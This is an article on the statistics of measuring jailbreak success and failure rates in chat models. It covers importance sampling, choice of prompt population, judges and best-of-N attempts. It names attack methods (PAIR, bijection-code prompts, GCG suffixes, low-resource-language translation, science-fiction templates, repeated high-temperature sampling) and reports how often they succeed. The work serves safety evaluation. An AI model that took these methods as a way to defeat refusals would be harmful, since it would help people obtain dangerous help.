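# Estimating jailbreak success rates by importance-weighted adversarial sampling

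## What is a jailbreak success rate, and why is it hard to count?

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should have refused, for example by disguising the request or using wording that the training did not cover. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, then decides whether the response counts as harmful compliance.

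People write some jailbreaks, and learned attackers write others. A learned attacker is a language model that researchers have trained or prompted to write prompts that defeat refusals. A good attacker finds failures quickly, but Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that makes a model fail does not establish how often the model fails.

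"Jailbreak success rate" can mean two things. The attack success rate is the share of an attacker's attempts that succeed. The failure rate is the probability that a prompt from some stated population, such as a month of ordinary use, gets a harmful response. A model might have an attack success rate of 30 per cent and a failure rate of one in a hundred thousand, because the attacker writes prompts that hardly anyone else would. The failure rate is the relevant one for deployment, and a small rate can still mean many harmful responses. If a service handles a billion prompts a day, a failure rate of one in a hundred thousand would produce about ten thousand harmful responses a day.

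### Prompt, response and verdict

The result of a jailbreak test depends on chance in three ways. The prompt is a random draw from a population of prompts. The response also varies, because a language model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, with some tokens more likely than others. The same prompt may therefore get a refusal once and compliance the next time. Finally, a human judge, or a judge model that samples its output, may give different verdicts on the same response.

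Because responses are random, testing one response per query can miss harmful responses that appear with repeated sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful queries with no jailbreak wording. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent of the queries when it answered each one once, taking the most likely token at every step. When 10,000 responses were sampled for each query, 74.0 per cent of the queries got at least one harmful response. For Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, the figure rose from the same 1.6 per cent to 63.9 per cent.

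The single responses and the 10,000 came from different ways of choosing tokens, so comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of sample size. Also, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one of the 10,000 responses for about 63 per cent of queries, even if every response were harmless. Still, *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that measured jailbreak success rises with the number of responses per prompt. This rise is almost inevitable, because if one response is harmful with probability f, the chance of at least one harmful response in k tries is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, which for f = 1/1,000 and k = 1,000 is again about 63 per cent. A success rate therefore means very little unless it is reported with the number of tries.

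The quantity to hold on to is the probability for a single response. Write f(x) for the probability that prompt x gets a harmful response from the model under test, at fixed sampling settings. If the model always takes the likeliest token, f(x) is either 0 or 1; otherwise it can lie anywhere between. (With a judge that errs, a test measures the chance of a harmful *verdict*, which is a different number.) Write P for the reference distribution, the stated population of prompts, so that P(x) is the probability of drawing prompt x from it. The failure rate μ is then the average of f(x) over P:

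μ = Σ P(x) f(x), summed over all prompts x.

Nothing in this definition fixes P, and a different choice of P gives a different μ for the same model.

Very different models can have the same failure rate μ. One model might fail every time on one prompt in a hundred thousand and never on the rest, while another might fail on every prompt once in a hundred thousand responses. Both have a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. An attacker who chooses prompts cleverly can expose the first model's failures more easily than an ordinary user can, but has no such advantage against the second. Everything that follows about attackers depends on failures being at least somewhat concentrated on particular prompts.

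### The cost of counting

The obvious way to estimate μ, usually called naive Monte Carlo, is to draw n prompts from P, collect one response to each, and report the share labeled harmful by the judge. Whatever the shape of f, each response has probability μ of being judged harmful, so this is equivalent to tossing a very lopsided coin n times.

How precise is the result? The standard error is the typical distance between estimate and truth if somebody repeated the whole test many times. For n independent tosses it is √(μ(1 − μ)/n). For a rare event the size of the error relative to μ matters more, since an error of 0.001 is small beside a rate of 10 per cent and ruinous beside a rate of 10⁻⁵. Dividing by μ gives a relative standard error r of about 1/√(nμ) when μ is small, and solving for n gives

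n ≈ 1/(μr²).

For μ = 10⁻⁵ and r = 10 per cent, n comes to ten million prompts. The tester can expect to see nμ failures, which here is 100, and a count of about 100 fluctuates by about 10, or 10 per cent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure for this case in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Each further factor of ten in rarity requires ten times as many prompts. Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, gives a hundred million samples for an event of probability 10⁻⁶ at the same precision.

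Counting works well when failures are less rare. Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI's reported violation rate of 0.0559 per cent for GPT-5.2-Thinking on internal safety benchmarks. At that rate, about 180,000 prompts would give a 10 per cent relative standard error, which is a large but feasible test. Counting becomes difficult at rates two or three orders of magnitude lower, because each prompt still requires a full response and a judgement, and nearly all of them end in an uninformative refusal.

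Often a tester sees no failures at all, but this still puts an upper limit on μ. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − μ)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nμ). If μ were 3/n, that probability would be about e⁻³, just under 5 per cent, and if μ were larger, it would be lower still. So after n trials without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that μ is below about 3/n. A higher confidence level raises the limit. Kim and colleagues, who test models on arithmetic problems, report an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ from a million trials without a failure, using a two-sided interval at 99 per cent confidence.

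Finding no failures in 313 prompts drawn at random from P shows only that μ is probably below 1 per cent. Finding none in 100,000 prompts is still consistent with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a model whose true rate is 10⁻⁵ would pass such a test 37 per cent of the time. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, observe that when the true probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the sample average is almost always 0, whether the truth is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The textbook error bar doesn't help, because its width is calculated from the observed failure rate. With no failures, the interval runs from 0 to 0, and Tuffin, in *Rare event simulation*, warns that most runs on a rare event will return this result.

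### Drawing from somewhere else

Physicists met the same difficulty in the 1940s. A thick radiation shield stops almost every neutron, so a simulation that follows neutrons one by one spends almost all its computing time on neutrons that never get through. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, traces the remedy to two reports of June 1949, one by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation and the other, a week later, by Gerald Goertzel. The method pushes simulated particles towards the regions that matter, then corrects the calculation for the push. It was first called "quota sampling", but statisticians already used that phrase for something else, so by 1950 Kahn and Goertzel had changed the name to "importance sampling". The statistician W. Edwards Deming remarked at the time that survey samplers had known the method for years. According to *Neutronics Calculation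 Advances at Los Alamos* (2021), radiation-transport codes still use the techniques set out in a 1957 Los Alamos report, including importance sampling.

For jailbreaks, the attacker does the pushing. Let Q be the proposal distribution, the one from which the tester actually draws prompts, with Q(x) the probability that the attacker writes prompt x. In words, the method is to draw prompts from Q and multiply each result by how much likelier that prompt is under P than under Q. That multiplier is the importance weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). In algebra:

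μ = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x) = Σ Q(x) w(x) f(x).

The middle step only multiplies and divides by Q(x). The right-hand side is an average over the attacker's prompts. A tester can estimate it by drawing n prompts from Q, recording w(x) for each prompt that gets a harmful response and 0 for the rest, and averaging the n values.

Imagine a population with only two prompts in it, one plain and one disguised.

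| Prompt | P(x) | Q(x) | w(x) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 | 0 |
| Disguised | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

The failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. The attacker sends the disguised prompt half the time and succeeds in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 per cent of attempts, so the attack success rate is 5,000 times the failure rate. Multiplying the attack success rate by the weight recovers the failure rate, since 0.05 × 0.0002 = 10⁻⁵. In a test of 2,000 attempts, the tester would expect about 100 successes, each with a weight of 0.0002, giving an estimate of 100 × 0.0002/2,000 = 10⁻⁵. The relative standard error is just under 10 per cent, a level of precision that naive Monte Carlo needed ten million prompts to reach.

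The example makes the method look better than it is, because both probabilities are known exactly and every failure carries the same weight. The attacker also sends the disguised prompt. If it never did, the estimate would be 0 however long the test ran.

Real prompts are long strings of tokens, and a coin-tossing example from Biondini illustrates how this affects the weights. The chance of at least 85 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³, and none of his 100,000 simulated runs had more than 75 heads. He then biases the coin to land heads 70 per cent of the time. Each head now carries a factor of 0.5/0.7 and each tail a factor of 0.5/0.3, and the weight of the whole run is the product of all 100 factors.

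For a run with exactly 85 heads, it is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A learned attacker that writes a prompt token by token leads to the same kind of product.

Importance sampling can also reweight responses instead of prompts. Yang et al. and Angell et al. hold the prompt fixed and reweight the model's random responses to it. Wu and Hilton reweight inputs, which is closer to reweighting an attacker's prompts.

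### What "unbiased" means

Statisticians judge a procedure like this by imagining repeating it many times, from the first draw to the final number. The bias is the difference between the average of the final numbers and the true value, and a procedure with zero bias is called unbiased. The variance measures how widely the final numbers scatter around their average, and its square root is the standard error. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so either one alone can make an estimate inaccurate.

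A procedure is consistent if, as n increases, the probability that its estimate falls within any fixed distance of the truth, however small, approaches 1. *Rare event simulation* (Garnier, 2020) states this property separately from unbiasedness for the ordinary sample average. Neither property implies the other. For example, a tester who runs a million prompts from P but reports only the first result has an unbiased procedure that does not improve with more prompts. A tester who adds one imaginary failure to the count has a biased procedure, but it is still consistent because the bias is 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

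Unbiasedness is thus a property of the procedure, not of any single estimate. If naive Monte Carlo uses 10,000 prompts and the true rate is 10⁻⁵, about 90 per cent of tests find no failures and give an estimate of 0. About 9 per cent find one failure and give 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high, and the few remaining tests give even higher estimates. The procedure is unbiased because the average over all tests is exactly 10⁻⁵, even though no single test of this size can give that value.

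## Which population of prompts does the rate describe?

A jailbreak test has no "true rate" to estimate until the tester specifies the prompt distribution P. The same prompts and verdicts can give an unbiased estimate of one rate and a very poor estimate of another. The table gives four rates that are easy to confuse, calculated for the two-prompt example above, in which the model never fails on the plain prompt and fails on the disguised one 10% of the time. P′ is any other distribution over the same prompts.

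| Rate | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over ordinary traffic | Σ P(x) f(x), where P is the mix of prompts that users send | 0.001 per cent |
| Failure rate over a fixed list | Plain average of f(x) over the listed requests | 1 per cent, if one prompt in a list of ten is disguised |
| Success rate of one attacker | Σ Q(x) f(x) | 5 per cent |
| Worst case near P | Largest Σ P′(x) f(x) over every P′ within a stated distance of P | 0.002 per cent, if no prompt may become more than twice as likely |

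A fixed list of K requests is also a population, in which P gives each listed request a probability of 1/K and every other prompt a probability of zero. A tester who runs the whole list has no sampling error from the choice of prompts, but the result depends on how the list was compiled. If two of the ten prompts were disguised, the rate in the table would double without any change in the model.

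Some lists include prompts that don't fit their label. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two.

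The success rate of one attacker is what a tester gets by drawing prompts from Q and leaving out the weights. Each attempt succeeds with probability Σ Q(x) f(x), so the share of successes is an unbiased estimate of exactly that sum. As an estimate of the failure rate over ordinary traffic, it has a bias of Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] f(x), which in the example is just under 5 percentage points. More attempts don't help, because they only pin down the 5 per cent more precisely. (If the attacker learns during the test, Q changes from one attempt to the next, and the share of successes describes a mixture of attackers.)

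### The worst population nearby

Perhaps the tester doesn't quite trust P, because next month's users may send more disguised prompts. Distributionally robust evaluation allows for this by taking the highest failure rate over a whole neighbourhood of P:

μ_worst = max Σ P′(x) f(x), over all P′ with D(P′, P) ≤ ρ.

D measures how far P′ lies from P, and ρ is the largest distance the tester allows. A common choice for D is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures built from the ratio P′(x)/P(x). (The f in the name is unrelated to f(x).) *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) puts such a neighbourhood around an evaluation distribution to choose prompts that still work when conditions shift. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to training, concentrating the updates on the attacks that the model handles worst. Both optimise against the worst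 case rather than report it as a failure rate.

A worst-case rate means little without its distance measure and radius. If no prompt may become more than twice as likely, the example model's rate can at most double, from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio under P′, a radius of 0.1 lets the disguised prompt grow from 0.01 per cent of traffic to about 2.3 per cent, and the worst-case rate is then 0.23 per cent. With the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between the ratio and 1 under P, the same radius gives a worst-case rate of 0.033 per cent.

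The rate under P′ carries information that μ lacks. One of the two models described earlier has failures concentrated on a few prompts, and its rate rises when P′ makes those prompts more common. The other has the same μ but fails equally often on every prompt, so its rate is the same under every P′.

Importance weighting is the wrong way to find this maximum. The weight P(x)/Q(x) removes the attacker's emphasis on failing prompts, but finding the worst case requires adding emphasis, and how much to add depends on f, which the tester is trying to learn. The tester can reweight the attacker's results to any named population P′. But if the tester does this for twelve populations and reports the largest estimate, the result tends to be too high, even when each estimate is unbiased. If all twelve rates were equal, for example, noise would still lift some estimates above the true rate, and the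 tester would report the highest. The estimate can also be too low. A sample of 1,000 prompts from P misses the disguised prompt about 90 per cent of the time, and if none of the sampled prompts failed, any reweighting of them gives a rate of zero.

### What goes into a published success rate

Benchmarks usually combine a fixed list of requests with an attacker that rewrites each one, perhaps many times. The judge checks the response against the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the published "attack success rate" is normally the share of *requests* on which the attacker succeeded, not the share of attempts. The two agree only when each request gets a single attempt.

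Chouldechova and colleagues treat every jailbreak success rate as an estimate of a population quantity. Defining that quantity requires stating what counts as success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and what the attacker is allowed to do. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the quantities they estimate are comparable. They find that jailbreak studies often make a mistake similar to comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another.

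One problem is that the rate can depend on the attack's settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In PAIR, a language model revises its prompt based on the target's replies. They tried three instruction templates at three depths of revision. Bijection learning teaches the target a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. They tried 36 settings for this attack. The last column below gives the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. For PAIR, it counts only the three templates at the greatest depth.

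| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean over settings | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three columns, along with the gap between best and mean as a fraction of the best (0.80 for bijection learning on Mistral-7B). They accept that the best setting alone gives a meaningful measure of what an attacker can do, but argue that an attacker can try several settings, and that different settings succeed on different requests.

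The mean gives every setting in the grid equal weight, so adding a few weak settings would lower it. Like μ, it is an average over a population that somebody chose. The last column is hard to interpret for a different reason. Each bijection setting produced one response per request, so counting a success in any of 36 settings also gives the attack 36 tries, and some of the increase may come from the extra tries rather than from the variety of settings.

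The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more than the settings do. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and judged the responses using three procedures. Attacks that translated the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic had a 96.0 per cent success rate under a rule that checks for the absence of refusal phrases. Their rate was 2.7 per cent when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was, which moved them from first place among the eight attacks to last. The team read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

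### Success within N attempts

A person who wants a harmful answer can keep asking, so the success rate depends on the number of attempts, N. If θ is the chance that a single attempt on a given request succeeds, the success rate within N independent attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ over requests, the formula given earlier for repeated responses.

Published comparisons have mixed these quantities up. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One, which only varies the model's sampling settings, scored 89 per cent. The other, GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request, scored 31 per cent. The first score came from selecting among 392 responses to each request, whereas GCG had only one response per request. If each response had a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed for 98 per cent of requests.

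They then tested repetition alone, sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature (which makes the choice of tokens more random). The success rate was 83 per cent. In an earlier study of the same model, which used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 per cent and most of the others scored below 60.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of responses allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the Vicuna model, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64 per cent with up to 25 responses, against 32 per cent for DeepInception, a science-fiction template, with one response. When both had at most five, rewriting fell to 16 per cent and DeepInception rose to 66. The lower limit also reduced the number of separate searches that rewriting could start, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of responses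 alone. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs and do not claim statistical significance.

The success rate after N attempts depends on how θ varies between requests, not just on the average rate per attempt. Suppose one attack always succeeds on a tenth of requests and never on the others, while a second succeeds a tenth of the time on every request. Both average 10 per cent per attempt, but after 20 attempts the first is still at 10 per cent and the second has reached 88 per cent. The number of requests with a small but nonzero θ is particularly important.

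Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model that variation directly. They assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Given θ, the number of successes in n attempts is binomial, as with coin tosses, and combining the two gives the Beta–Binomial model. Averaging (1 − θ)ᴺ over the Beta distribution leads, for large N, to

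success within N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share of requests that still resist after N attempts thus shrinks as N^(−α). When α is small, many requests have a θ close to zero, and the curve flattens early. With α = 1 and β = 9 the average is 10 per cent per attempt, and 92 per cent of requests fall within 100 attempts. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 the average is also 10 per cent, but only 41 per cent fall.

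To forecast the rate at large N, the authors make n attempts on each request, fit α to the counts of successes, and extend the observed rate at n along the curve:

success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) · (n/N)^α.

The test used 159 HarmBench requests, three attackers, two target models and two judges. The Beta–Binomial forecast used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, and was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The simpler method, which plugs each request's observed success rate θ into 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ, was off by 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate at 1,000 attempts was 75.2 per cent, while the simpler method predicted 63.4 per cent and the Beta–Binomial forecast was 74.3 per cent. Rankings also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini,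 randomly changing the letters of a request worked less well than a trained attacker on the first attempt, but better by the fifteenth.

These forecasts are accurate in the cases tested, but they aren't unbiased in the sense used here. With fewer than N attempts per request, no estimator of success within N attempts can be unbiased for all values of θ, so the forecasts depend on the Beta curve. Feng and colleagues also warn that α and β are specific to the chosen set of requests and may change with it. Importance weights can therefore correct for which prompts the attacker chose, but not for how often somebody repeats them. A weighted test with one response per prompt estimates the rate at N = 1.

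### Where P could come from

Logged traffic is the obvious source of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues give it as a case where comparing rates between kinds of harm is clearly reasonable, because if users really send these prompts, a higher rate for one kind means that harmful compliance is more frequent in actual use, rather than that the test was harder.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for a model that has no users yet. The researchers sample user messages uniformly from the previous model's conversations, keep each conversation up to that point, and let the new model write the next response. A grader model labels the responses, and the share with a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025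 to March 2026. The study's P is narrower than "ordinary use" because it leaves out business and API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

After GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI compared its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in real traffic. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median error across this and earlier releases was a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the change in users' prompts from one model to the next would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

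OpenAI also had prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave, which makes them closer to an attacker's sample. Among the 13 categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half, these prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in 7, and the simulation in 12. However, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model gave forecasts that were, on average, no worse than the simulation's.

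Outsiders can't see these logs. When Williams and colleagues replaced them with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The larger error is tolerable for judging whether a rate is nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

Replaying traffic is still naive Monte Carlo, so it needs the large number of samples described earlier. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and then correcting for the skew, which is the idea behind importance sampling. They leave this to future work. To weight a prompt that an attacker has just written, the tester would need to know its probability, P(x). A log only lists prompts that people have already sent, so a new one would count as having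 probability zero.

A template can give each prompt a known probability. A sentence with three blanks and 20 possible fillers for each generates 8,000 prompts, and if the fillers are equally likely and no two combinations coincide, each prompt has probability 1/8,000. The resulting rate describes only that template, and the attacker has to stay within it. A language model is more flexible because it assigns a probability to any string of tokens. The tester can define P as the language model's output distribution, perhaps after training the model on logged prompts. The rate is then well defined, but it describes the language model's approximation of user prompts, which is probably least reliable for the rare, oddly worded prompts on which a target model fails.

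### Attackers who adapt

All of these sources fix P before the test, but real attackers adapt. If a developer trains a model to refuse the disguised prompt in the example, the failure rate under the old P falls to zero. Attackers will then look for another disguise, which may have had zero probability under the old P. On this view, the population of attacks depends on the model under attack, so a rate under any fixed P applies only until the model is released.

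Despite this objection, the rate can still be used to compare models. If two models are tested on prompts from the same P, with the same sampling settings and judge, a difference between their failure rates comes from the models. It can show that a new version complies less often with prompts that people are known to send, even if attackers later change their methods. But the comparison holds only for that P. If the models are weak against different disguises, their order depends on which disguise is more common in P. A developer who trains against the prompts in P can also lower the failure rate without making the next attack any harder.

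How much adaptation matters depends on who causes the failures. Much harmful output may come from people who aren't trying to defeat the model, and their habits seem to change slowly. Williams and colleagues attribute a factor of only 2.5 to changing prompts, whereas rates in the table at the start differ by factors of a thousand. But they compared successive models in one product line, and they say their results are no evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do. For a determined attacker, who will try many prompts and needs only one to work, the probability of success within N attempts reflects the danger better than any average over ordinary traffic.

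## When does reweighting attack prompts give an unbiased estimate?

A weighted estimate is unbiased under a few conditions on how the tester draws, weights and counts prompts. If these hold, a poor attacker makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

### The result and its proof

Suppose a tester draws n prompts, X₁ to Xₙ, from Q and collects one response to each. Write Yᵢ = 1 if the judge labels the i-th response harmful and Yᵢ = 0 otherwise. The estimate is

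μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(Xᵢ) Yᵢ, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

If the tester fixes n in advance and Q(x) > 0 for every prompt with P(x) f(x) > 0, then E[μ̂] = μ, where E is the average over repetitions of the whole test.

The proof looks at a single draw. If the attacker writes prompt x, Yᵢ equals 1 with probability f(x), so w(x) Yᵢ has an average of w(x) f(x). Averaging over the attacker's choice of prompt multiplies this by Q(x), which cancels as before and leaves

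E[w(Xᵢ) Yᵢ] = Σ P(x) f(x), summed over the prompts with Q(x) > 0.

Any prompt missing from the sum has P(x) f(x) = 0, so the sum is μ. Each term of the estimate therefore has mean μ, and so does the average of n terms.

The argument works for any n, even n = 1. It doesn't need independent draws, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the terms are related. An attacker could write ten variations on a theme at a time, provided that each prompt, taken alone, has distribution Q. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the usual error bar would be too narrow if related prompts tend to fail together.

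### Why one response per prompt is enough

A single response gives little information about f(x). If f(x) is 0.001, Yᵢ is almost always 0 and occasionally 1, and neither is a good estimate of f(x). But the proof only requires Yᵢ to equal f(x) on average, and the errors on individual prompts cancel over the whole test.

Extra responses reduce only the part of the variance that comes from the model's randomness. Suppose the tester can afford m responses and spends k of them on each prompt, so that there are m/k independent prompts. The variance of the estimate is then

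[k · Var(w f) + E(w² f (1 − f))] / m,

which is smallest at k = 1. If new prompts cost nothing to write, the tester should always prefer a new prompt to a second response.

This changes if the tester wants to know f(x) for one particular prompt. For instance, Angell and colleagues draw 1,000 responses per query even after modifying the model to make harmful responses more common.

The response can also combine several model outputs. Kim and colleagues ask a model the same arithmetic question K times and count a failure when the majority answer is wrong. One such vote per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the vote's failure rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one question template, that rate was 0.15 per cent with four answers and 0.061 per cent with 16.

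### A four-class example

Suppose every prompt falls into one of four classes. P and Q give the classes different probabilities but have the same distribution over prompts within each class, so every prompt in a class has the same weight.

| Class | P | Q | w | f | Q × f | P × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.05 | 19.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.0199 | 0.25 | 0.0796 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 1.99 × 10⁻⁵ |
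| C | 0.00009 | 0.60 | 0.00015 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 1.80 × 10⁻⁵ |
| D | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.17025 | 4.29 × 10⁻⁵ |

In 10,000 attempts, the tester can expect 2.5 successes from class B, 1,200 from C and 500 from D, which is an attack success rate of 17 per cent. Multiplied by their weights, these counts become 0.199, 0.18 and 0.05, which add up to 0.429. Dividing by 10,000 gives a failure rate of 4.29 × 10⁻⁵, about 4,000 times lower than the attack success rate.

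Class B accounts for 46 per cent of the failure rate but only about one success in 700, because its prompts rarely work and are common in ordinary use. (An estimate that relies on two or three successes will be noisy, though not biased.)

### Prompts that the attacker never writes

If Q never produces class D, the sum in the proof loses D's term. The expected estimate falls from 4.29 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.79 × 10⁻⁵, or by 12 per cent. It doesn't matter how the attacker divides D's share among the other classes, since the weights adjust. In general the bias is

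−Σ P(x) f(x), summed over prompts with Q(x) = 0.

Omitting prompts from the attacker's range can therefore only lower the estimate. The size of the drop depends on those prompts' share of μ, not on how well they work. For example, omitting B, where one attempt in a thousand succeeds, would lower the estimate by 46 per cent.

Leaving out A would not bias the estimate, because the model never fails there. Kim and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both state the support condition in this exact form, requiring coverage only where failures can happen. Angell and colleagues require that the proposal can produce every prompt the original distribution can. This stricter condition is easier to check, because a tester doesn't know in advance which prompts can make the model fail.

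Test results rarely reveal a gap in Q's coverage. The weights of all n draws, successes or not, should average 1 when Q covers everything in P. When Q omits D, they average 0.99999, a difference too small for any realistic test to detect. Yang and colleagues likewise note that a tester cannot use the observed weights to confirm that their proposals cover failures the tester has not observed.

One remedy is to draw from P itself with a fixed probability λ, which makes the proposal (1 − λ)Q + λP. Hesterberg (1995) introduced this defensive mixture in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. It can produce every prompt that P can, and it keeps every weight at or below 1/λ. The denominator of each weight must be the prompt's probability under the mixture, whichever component it came from. If the tester instead gave prompts from P a weight of 1 and prompts from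 the attacker a weight of P(x)/Q(x), the estimate would still be 10 per cent too low at λ = 0.1 if the attacker missed D.

The right weights remove the bias. But the mixture draws a D prompt only once in a million attempts, so 99 per cent of tests with 10,000 attempts would still miss D. The estimate is right on average because a D failure gets a weight of 10 in the rare test that includes one.

Angell and colleagues mix at every token instead of once per text. This also guarantees support, but the cap on the weight is much weaker. With a share α at each of T tokens, the weight can reach α⁻ᵀ, which is 10²⁰ for α = 0.1 and T = 20.

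### Weights that are exact and normalised

P(x) and Q(x) must be probabilities that each sum to 1 over the same set of prompts. If a tester uses scores proportional to P in place of P, and they sum to 3, the estimate will be three times too high. Errors that vary from prompt to prompt are harder to correct than a constant factor and need separate treatment.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n removes an unknown constant, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. This self-normalised estimate is consistent but not unbiased, since the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Whiteley, in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on importance sampling, gives the bias as approximately

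[μ Var(w) − Cov(w, wY)] / n.

For the four classes, the bias is about 19μ/n, so the estimate is on average about 2 per cent too high with 1,000 attempts and about 0.2 per cent too high with 10,000.

Self-normalising also makes the support condition stricter. If the attacker never writes class A prompts, the ordinary estimate is still unbiased, but the weights average 0.02 instead of 1. Dividing by their sum then gives an estimate near 0.0021, 50 times too high. This error could realistically happen, because a capable attacker has no reason to write harmless everyday prompts.

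### The distribution that actually produced the prompt

The probability in the weight's denominator has to describe the sampler as the tester ran it, including its instructions, its temperature and any filter applied before the prompt reaches the target. Suppose a filter discards prompts by a fixed rule, such as removing those that have drifted off topic, and passes a fraction a of them. Each surviving prompt x then has probability Q(x)/a, where Q(x) is its probability before filtering. Using Q(x) instead makes the weights too large by a factor of 1/a. The discarded prompts are also gaps in support, because the filtered sampler can never produce them.

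Truncated decoding causes both problems. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then scales those probabilities up to sum to 1. The table treats the choice of class in the example as a single token and compares weights that use the scaled-up probabilities with weights that use the original ones.

| Setting | Classes kept | Correct weights | Original Q in the weights |
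|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | A, B, C, D | 4.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.29 × 10⁻⁵ |
| p = 0.9 | B, C, D | 4.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.52 × 10⁻⁵ |
| p = 0.8 | B, C | 3.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.46 × 10⁻⁵ |

At p = 0.8, the sampler can no longer draw D. Using the wrong weights hides this, because they inflate the estimate by 18 per cent, which more than offsets the 12 per cent loss. In real prompts, the error recurs at every token. At p = 0.95, each token can inflate the weight by a factor of up to 1/0.95, which compounds to as much as 13 over 50 tokens. Correct weights remove the inflation, but the sampler still has zero probability of drawing a prompt that contains even one dropped token.

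Truncating the *target's* output distribution does not bias the estimate when the weights are on prompts. It changes f(x), so the tester estimates the model's failure rate at that setting. Kim and colleagues, for instance, run Qwen2.5-Math-7B at p = 0.8, as its developers recommend.

A tester may also use several attackers. If each writes a number of prompts fixed in advance, the tester can get an unbiased estimate by computing each prompt's weight from either the distribution of the attacker that wrote it or the average of all the attackers' distributions, weighted by how many prompts each writes. With the average, the estimate can be unbiased even if one attacker never produces certain prompts, as long as another attacker can.

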